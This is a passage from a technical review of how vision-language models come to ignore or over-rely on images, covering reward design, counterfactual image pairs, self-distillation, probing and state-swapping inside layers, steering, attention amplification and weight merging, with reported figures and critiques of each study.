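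Ye and colleagues found that rewards for correct answers can weaken some visual skills and strengthen others. They tested the 3B model on counterfactual pairs of plots, where it had to find a named point and read its coordinates. After 400 steps of training with real diagrams, its accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the share of plot pairs it solved fell from 45.5% to about 41%. They also trained the image encoder in these runs, which may have contributed to the decline. In a shorter experiment with a frozen encoder, the 7B model improved on the same test by 3.5 points.

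They then built a task that requires the image. Each plot shows labelled points, and a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" doesn't name the point. Each question is also paired with a second plot, for which the answer may differ. The training set had 2,880 questions, and they kept the encoder and connector frozen.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on plots with more points than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps of training. At 30 steps, the gain was about 32 points from training with real plots and essentially zero from training with grey images. Adding a caption that let the model get the answer from the text cut the gain to 12 points, even though the plots were still there. All these runs used the same algorithm and reward, so whether the model learned to use the images depended on whether the questions required them.

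Training only on these plots made the model worse at ordinary questions. In a comparison after 30 steps, its accuracy on ViRL39K, a general set of visual questions, fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. When one third of the training data was plots and two thirds was ordinary questions, accuracy on ViRL39K was 51.9%, and accuracy on the difficult plots rose by 27.5 points, compared with 33 points for plots alone. The plots were all computer-generated, so it is uncertain how well the approach works with photographs. The natural equivalent for photographs would be to reward correct answers on counterfactual pairs.

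A reward can also favour partial use of the evidence. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, studied questions about several images and found that models often answer from only one. On questions that require more than one image, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score only from 40.7 to 41.7. Their method instead gives more of the credit to tokens that depend on the combination of images. For each token, they calculate

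cₜ = log p(yₜ | all images) − maxₖ log p(yₜ | image k only)

and increase the token's weight in the update when cₜ is higher than average for the answer. The score rose to 46.7. Comparing with the text alone, in place of the best single image, gave 44.4, and shuffling the values among tokens gave 41.3. The text-only comparison is the version that could apply to questions about one photograph, but Cho and colleagues trained on 49,000 examples with several images.

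### Rewards for using a particular input

*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) rewards the model directly for using the image. It scores the tokens of a response with the original image and again with a masked one, and the reward is larger the more their probability drops when the image is masked. This requires no correct answer, so the method can train on unlabelled images. But a wrong answer can depend on the image as much as a right one, so such a reward can only supplement a reward for correctness.

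Several rewards of this general kind have failed. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that take images and sound. Here the shortcut runs the other way: asked whether a cello is audible, a model may answer from a picture of a cello. To measure this, they take two clips with different answers and form all four combinations of image and sound. In each combination, they record the margin m = log p(yes) − log p(no). Let E_sound be the average change in m from swapping the sound, and E_image the average change from swapping the image. The shortcut index is

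S = |E_image| / (|E_sound| + |E_image|),

which should be zero for a question about sound. If m is 2 when both inputs support "yes", −2 when both support "no", and 0 when they disagree, both effects are 2 and the index is 0.5. The indices for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o-2.6 were close to this value.

Ma and Lin tried six versions of reinforcement learning on models based on Qwen2.5-Omni, and none removed the shortcut. In four of them, another model judged the response's description of the sound and picture. Three of these increased the effect of the image on questions about sound, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. One judge rewarded visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound. GRPO with rewards only for correctness and format also increased the image's effect more than it increased the sound's. Adding the recombined clips to GRPO's training data lowered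 the index by only 0.02.

They rejected a seventh design before training. It would have rewarded a response if swapping the sound reversed the final answer and swapping the image did not. None of the responses to 179 test prompts would have earned this reward, because the final answer depended far more on the reasoning the model had already written than on the sound or the image. The visual-dependence reward in *Same Answer, Different Evidence* may partly avoid this problem because it scores the reasoning tokens.

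Supervised training on the recombined clips worked much better. Each label matched the clip's sound for questions about sound and its picture for questions about the picture. Training used 6,176 combinations from 2,036 pairs and raised the correct answer's score above the alternative's. On unseen questions about sound, the shortcut index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and the model followed the sound 13.7 points more often when the sound and picture conflicted. The improvement lasted through 8,274 further steps of GRPO. Removing an input during training instead of swapping it left the index about twice as high, presumably because a missing input doesn't contradict the other one.

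### Learning from a closer view of the image

Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole answer one reward, which gives little information about where the model should have used the image. Self-distillation provides a signal for every token. The model (the student) writes an answer from the ordinary input. A copy of the model (the teacher) receives extra information and calculates probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the extra information is the correct answer, the teacher can give the right tokens high probability without using the image.

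Aniri, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD-V*, instead give the teacher an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image. A second teacher gets the same crop with a random rectangle blacked out. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the probabilities from the clear and the masked crop, the difference for token yₜ of the student's answer is

δₜ = log q⁺(yₜ) − log q⁻(yₜ).

Only tokens with a positive δₜ count. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

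L = (1/T) Σ δₜ D(q⁺ₜ, pₜ),

where the sum runs over those tokens, pₜ is the student's distribution at position t, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. About half of the tokens counted. At test time, the student receives only the ordinary image.

The researchers call this "modality balance" and compared it with other methods using the same 6,200 training examples. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy on six tests.

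| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Supervised finetuning | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 69.7% |
| Self-distillation, teacher given the correct answer | 69.3% |
| Self-distillation, teacher given a crop (Vision-OPD) | 77.1% |
| OPD-V | 80.0% |

Larger models improved too, from 69.8% to 77.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 68.9% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. With the clear-crop teacher alone, Qwen3.5-4B reached 74.6%. Adding a second teacher that was given no image lowered this to 72.2%, so the second teacher has to be given a partly hidden image to help.

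Most of the test questions are about small details in large photographs, and training with enlarged crops is well suited to these. The gain may therefore come from perceiving small details better rather than from relying less on the text prior. Aniri and colleagues measured attention to the image but didn't test whether the trained model's answers change correctly when the image does. The method also requires the location of the relevant region in every training image. An inspector can supply this by drawing a box around each screw, which takes less work than writing out the reasoning, but every experiment here used more than several hundred examples.

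## Finding where the image is lost inside a trained model, and correcting it there

If a finetuned model fails on counterfactual pairs, it helps to find out before retraining whether the cause is poor encoding or visual suppression. The answers look the same either way, but the model's internal states can differ, and anyone with the weights can examine them.

### Reading a layer and swapping its state

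A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). After each layer, every token has a vector called its state. The model computes the first token of its answer from the state at the prompt's last token, called the answer position. Information from the image has to reach that position to affect the first token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the image, such as the number of legs on a bird, from the states at one layer. The VLM stays frozen. If the probe is accurate on new images, the states contain the information. But the model may not use it, and a flexible probe can compute a count from cues that the model never combines.

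Swapping states tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on both images of a counterfactual pair, copy the state at one layer from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers finish. Suppose the ordinary photograph shows an ostrich with two legs and the edited one shows three. If m is the score for "3" minus the score for "2", the effect of a swap at layer l is

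Δ = m(ordinary image, with the edited image's state at layer l) − m(ordinary image).

If Δ is zero, the difference between the two states has no effect on the model's preference. For a model that answers incorrectly, probes at two places narrow down the problem:

| Correct answer readable from the image vectors | Correct answer readable at the answer position | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The detail was lost before the language model |
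| Yes | No | The detail doesn't reach the answer position, or the model doesn't interpret it |
| Yes | Yes | Visual suppression |

An inspector with 50 photographs of sound parts and 50 of damaged ones can train such a probe. If every photograph comes with the same question, the states at the answer position differ only because of the image, so the probe can't use the wording to tell the two groups apart. The probe can overfit, because a state in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 3,584 numbers, far more than there are photographs, so only its accuracy on photographs left out of its training is informative.

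### A late jump in a counting task

In the same paper as their blur study, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to predict the object count, using 19,753 ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model gave the usual count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these failures, the probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 62.5%. Both figures are based only on layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In later layers, the usual count became more probable than the true one.

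Between half and five-eighths of the failures therefore look like visual suppression. This may be an overestimate, because the true count had to pass the threshold at only one of several layers. A useful baseline would be how often a count that is neither the true one nor the usual one passes the same test.

For each of their 197 counterfactual pairs, the researchers then compared how far the edit moved the probe's preference towards the new count with how far it moved the model's own preference. In layers 12 to 23 (numbered from 0), a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's preference went with a change of 0.12 logits in the model's. In layers 24 to 35, the same shift went with a change of 0.88 logits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B showed a similar rise, which began between 59% and 77% of the way through their layers.

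A late rise is not in itself a fault. The last layer's state determines the output directly, so the two have to be closely related there even in a model that counts perfectly. The swaps, which Zhou and colleagues carried out only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, are more informative:

| State copied from the edited image's run | Average change in preference towards the edited count |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 logits |
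| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 logits |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 logits |
| Output of the last layer | 0.301 logits |

A layer's attention step brings in information from other positions, while its feed-forward step works on each position separately. The jump of 0.160 logits (95% interval 0.096 to 0.233) at layer 27's attention step therefore suggests that about half of the edit's total effect reaches the answer position at that step. Neighbouring layers had no comparable jump.

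Copying the last layer's output transfers everything the edit changed, so the last row gives the edit's total effect. The edit moved the model's preference by only 0.301 logits, which multiplies the odds of the new count by 1.35. A model that favoured "2" over "3" by 20 to 1 would still favour it by about 15 to 1. Even the late states contain only a weak trace of the third leg, and copying them would rarely correct an answer.

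All these questions ask for a count from one to nine, and the causal tests cover only one model, with 3 billion parameters. Information about a hairline crack or a shadow on a radiograph could be lost at a different stage.

### What finetuning on the pairs changed

Zhou and colleagues also finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on counterfactual pairs with GRPO and LoRA, which raised accuracy on the pictures they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. To find out which layers were responsible, they transplanted layers from the finetuned model into the original. Transplanting only the middle layers gave an accuracy of 24.3%. When they transplanted layers from the last one backwards, the largest gain in accuracy came from extending the transplant to the final 14 to 20 layers. The improvement evidently needed changes in both the middle and late layers. This evidence is rough, because layers from two differently trained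 models may not work well together.

The 9,300 training images consisted of only about 300 originals and 30 copies of each, with varied colour, noise and compression. This is encouraging for someone with few photographs.

However, the model could have memorised the pictures, because the training and test images both came from the VLMBias benchmark and the researchers describe no separate test set. They also had the model describe the object and the visual evidence before answering, which may have helped on its own.

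### Redrawing the image from the last layer

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the image survives through a model's last layer by training an image generator to reconstruct it from the image tokens' states after that layer alone. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. They trained the generator only on ordinary photographs, so it would not have learned to add a third leg to a bird.

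Two people then examined the reconstructions of edited animals. The reconstructions kept the unusual number of legs in 93.4% of pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for the other two models, although all three models answered almost none of the corresponding questions correctly. They kept unusual colours, sizes and weights in 92 to 98% of cases.

The encoder is therefore unlikely to have lost these details. But the reconstructions are weaker evidence of suppression than the probes, because each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so visual detail can reach the last layer without further processing. If a bird is redrawn with three legs, the model kept the picture but may not have counted the legs. Li and colleagues also limit their conclusion to coarse features, because encoders do discard fine texture and small objects, and hairline cracks are closer to those.

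### When a model cannot disregard the image

A model can also follow the image when it shouldn't. When Li and colleagues showed a VLM a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked for the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell, it answered "red".

To measure both kinds of failure, they collected 3,049 examples in which the image contradicts expectation. They asked each question once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model passes an example if it chooses the depicted answer in the first case and the usual answer in the second. As with counterfactual pairs, a model that chooses at random passes 25% of the time. The table gives averages over six models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

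| Model | Follows the image when told to | Ignores the image when told to | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Finetuned | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| Released, with steering | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |

The released models failed to disregard the image in 31% of cases. They relied more on the image for colour and size, and more on the prior for counts, weights and an object's surroundings. Making a model rely more on every image could therefore worsen some answers, for example when a user uploads a photo of a damaged part and asks what an intact one looks like.

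The finetuning used LoRA and only 1,136 examples, mostly about what surrounds or characterises an object. The examples paired the same image and question with two instructions that required different answers. Performance on colour and size also improved, but performance on counting improved less and on weight hardly at all. Like Deng and colleagues' 1,000 examples with misleading text, this shows that a small finetuning set can make a model use the image more.

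Li and colleagues then swapped attention outputs at the answer position between runs with opposite instructions. In each finetuned model, swapping them in a limited band of layers was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The widest band covered 12 layers, and the band's depth varied between models.

Steering changes the state directly, without an instruction. The researchers learned a direction u, a vector of length 1, along which the state reflects the choice between image and prior. They then replace the component of the state h along u with a constant c:

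h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu.

The value of c determines whether the model favours the image or the prior. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along u is 2. Changing it to c = 5 gives h′ = (3.8, 3.4) and leaves the part of h at right angles to u unchanged.

A random direction lowered the combined score to 5.9%, so the gain depends on using the learned direction. The first column is the relevant one for someone who always wants the model to follow the image. Steering raised that score by 9 points and finetuning raised it by 17. Under stricter scoring, which requires the exact expected wording, the combined score rose from 8.2% to 17.9% with steering and to 35.9% with finetuning. Steering also needs a training set of conflicting examples to find the direction, so it saves little labelling. All the test questions involved a conflict, so steering's effect on ordinary questions is unknown.

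### Is the attention mechanism to blame?

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in the attention mechanism instead of the training data. When one position reads from another, the model computes a score

s = q·k / √d,

where q is the reading position's query vector, k is the other position's key vector and d is their length. The attention weight is proportional to eˢ.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, found that the keys of image tokens and text tokens form separate groups. They measured the separation with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. At an early layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, it was between 0.57 and 0.95 between image and text keys, and at most 0.09 between two sets of keys of the same kind. They argue that the language model's queries, learned mainly from text, fit text keys better. If the mismatch lowers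 an image token's attention score by 2, the token's attention relative to a text token falls to 14% of what it would otherwise be.

The remedy gives image and text keys separate LoRA corrections, with a small gate that chooses between them, and adds a loss that draws the image and text keys closer together. With all three models, it beat ordinary LoRA on all 14 benchmarks, some of which have small training sets. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was finetuned on 1,200 examples from MMStar, ordinary LoRA lowered its accuracy from 65.7% to 61.7%, while the new method raised it to 66.7%. With 1,800 radiology questions, ordinary LoRA raised the score from 59.9% to 62.8%, and the new method raised it to 63.6%.

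The gains are weak evidence that separated keys cause visual neglect. By itself, the loss that draws the keys together raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by only 0.06 points, while the loss that trains the gate raised it by 1.78 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two losses helped about equally. Some reported gains may also be too large. Qwen3-VL-8B's 75.0% on MMStar matches the best of 27 settings that Zheng and colleagues tried, although even the worst setting (71.7%) beat ordinary LoRA (70.3%).

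Wu and colleagues argue that each image token receives little attention compared with a text token because attention is spread across many redundant image tokens. To test this, they repeated the non-text input in models for audio, time series and graphs. With audio, a text token initially received 1.2 times as much attention as an audio token in the last layers. Repeating the audio tokens five times raised the ratio to 6.7, and repeating them ten times raised it to 8.7.

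This ratio can rise without the image losing any influence. Suppose one attention head attends only to the 50 text tokens and another attends only to the 500 image tokens. On average across the two heads, each text token receives ten times as much attention as each image token. If every image token appears ten times, the ratio rises to 100, but the image still receives half of all attention.

Wu and colleagues also removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens on MMMU-Pro. Keeping the most relevant tokens lowered the ratio from 15.6 to 3.5 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 33.7% compared with 33.2%. Keeping random tokens lowered the ratio just as much, but accuracy fell to 30.3%, so a more even balance of attention didn't improve accuracy by itself. Among the questions with the highest ratios, removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%. Among those with the lowest ratios, removing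 it raised accuracy from 15% to 20%. They conclude that the model attends least to images when it most needs them. But the image also affected accuracy most where the ratio was highest, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much the model ignores the image.

The finetuning results are hard to reconcile with a fixed structural limit on how much models use the image. Finetuning on counterfactual pairs and on opposite instructions made models follow the image more without changing their basic design. Ye and colleagues' training on plots had the same effect with the encoder frozen. But Shin and colleagues' video questions taught a model of the same family a text shortcut. Whether a model uses the image seems to depend more on what the training examples reward than on the model's structure.

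The structure may still make text easier to learn from, and the two explanations can overlap. Ordinary LoRA can change queries and keys, so finetuning on counterfactual pairs might work partly by improving the match between them. Measuring the keys before and after such finetuning would help show whether it does.

### Amplifying attention to the image

Attention can also be a point of intervention when the model answers. Some methods multiply the scores of image tokens by a factor m, such as 1.2, while the model writes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVAA*, examined a fixed factor of 1.2 on 200 examples with LLaVA-NeXT-7B. It corrected many hallucinated words, but left others in place and introduced new ones. They therefore adjust the factor at every word:

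mₜ = 1 + (M − 1) rₜ₋₁,

where M is the maximum factor, between 1.1 and 1.3 depending on the model, and r is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the risk that the previous word was a hallucination. The risk is higher if the model was uncertain or if the image tokens' states gave the word little support. The method also divides the scores of the prompt's text tokens by a constant.

The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object. PAI is an earlier method with a fixed factor.

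| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 58.8% | 41.4% |
| Fixed factor (PAI) | 39.6% | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| Adaptive factor (SAVAA) | 28.8% | 46.0% | 34.4% |

The fixed factor made two of the three models worse. The adaptive factor improved all three, but on another test the share of pictured objects covered by the models' descriptions fell by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found that too large a factor can degrade the output, especially for Qwen3-VL-8B.

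Because attention scores can be negative, amplifying them by multiplication, as the formula does, can draw attention away from some parts of the image. A factor of 1.2 raises a score of 3 to 3.6, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by 1.8, but it lowers a score of −2 to −2.4, which reduces that weight by a third.

The method does little for short answers. The risk starts at zero, so the first token gets no amplification, and that token often determines a yes/no answer. Gains on POPE's yes/no questions were accordingly modest. This is a serious limitation for a finetuned model that only has to answer whether a screw is missing.

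### Merging the language model back in

In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights without training. They first hid the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. Scores rose quickly as this cutoff moved through the middle layers, then levelled off, so access to the image in the late layers added little. They argue that training on images has damaged the late layers' language skills, including the ability to direct attention to the right part of a picture.

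Their remedy mixes the attention weights of the late layers with those of the original language model:

W = λ₁W_LM + λ₂W_VLM.

On five released models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.8 points on MMStar, 0.6 to 2.1 on MMMU and 0.2 to 1.0 on POPE. The largest gain was 4.6 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a test with real-world photographs. In that model, the share of attention from the question to the image in the late layers rose from about 0.1 to 0.3.

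Every reported score improved, but Wang and colleagues chose the best mixture for each combination of model and task. The mixtures they searched included the unchanged model (λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1), so the best one could hardly score lower than the original. The choice of layers also matters. Merging the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its MMMU score by 5 points, and merging all layers lowered its score on the real-world photographs by 7.6 points. The Qwen models were less sensitive to this choice.

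Restoring part of a language model seems a strange way to reduce reliance on text, and the benchmarks don't specifically test models on images that contradict expectations. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the merged layers include the one where Zhou and colleagues found information from the image reaching the answer position. Merging could therefore strengthen the text prior where the image has most of its effect, so a test with counterfactual pairs is essential.

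The tests of attention amplification and of merging used released models, not models finetuned on little data. For a model finetuned with LoRA, a related mixture is easy to try. LoRA adds a correction BA to the released weights W₀, so mixing the released and finetuned weights gives

(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + λBA.

This only scales the correction, so if finetuning taught the model a text shortcut, a smaller λ should weaken both the shortcut and whatever useful skill the model learned. An inspector could compare λ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on some of the held-out counterfactual pairs, then check the chosen value on the rest, since the best of several settings tends to perform better on the pairs used to choose it than on new ones.
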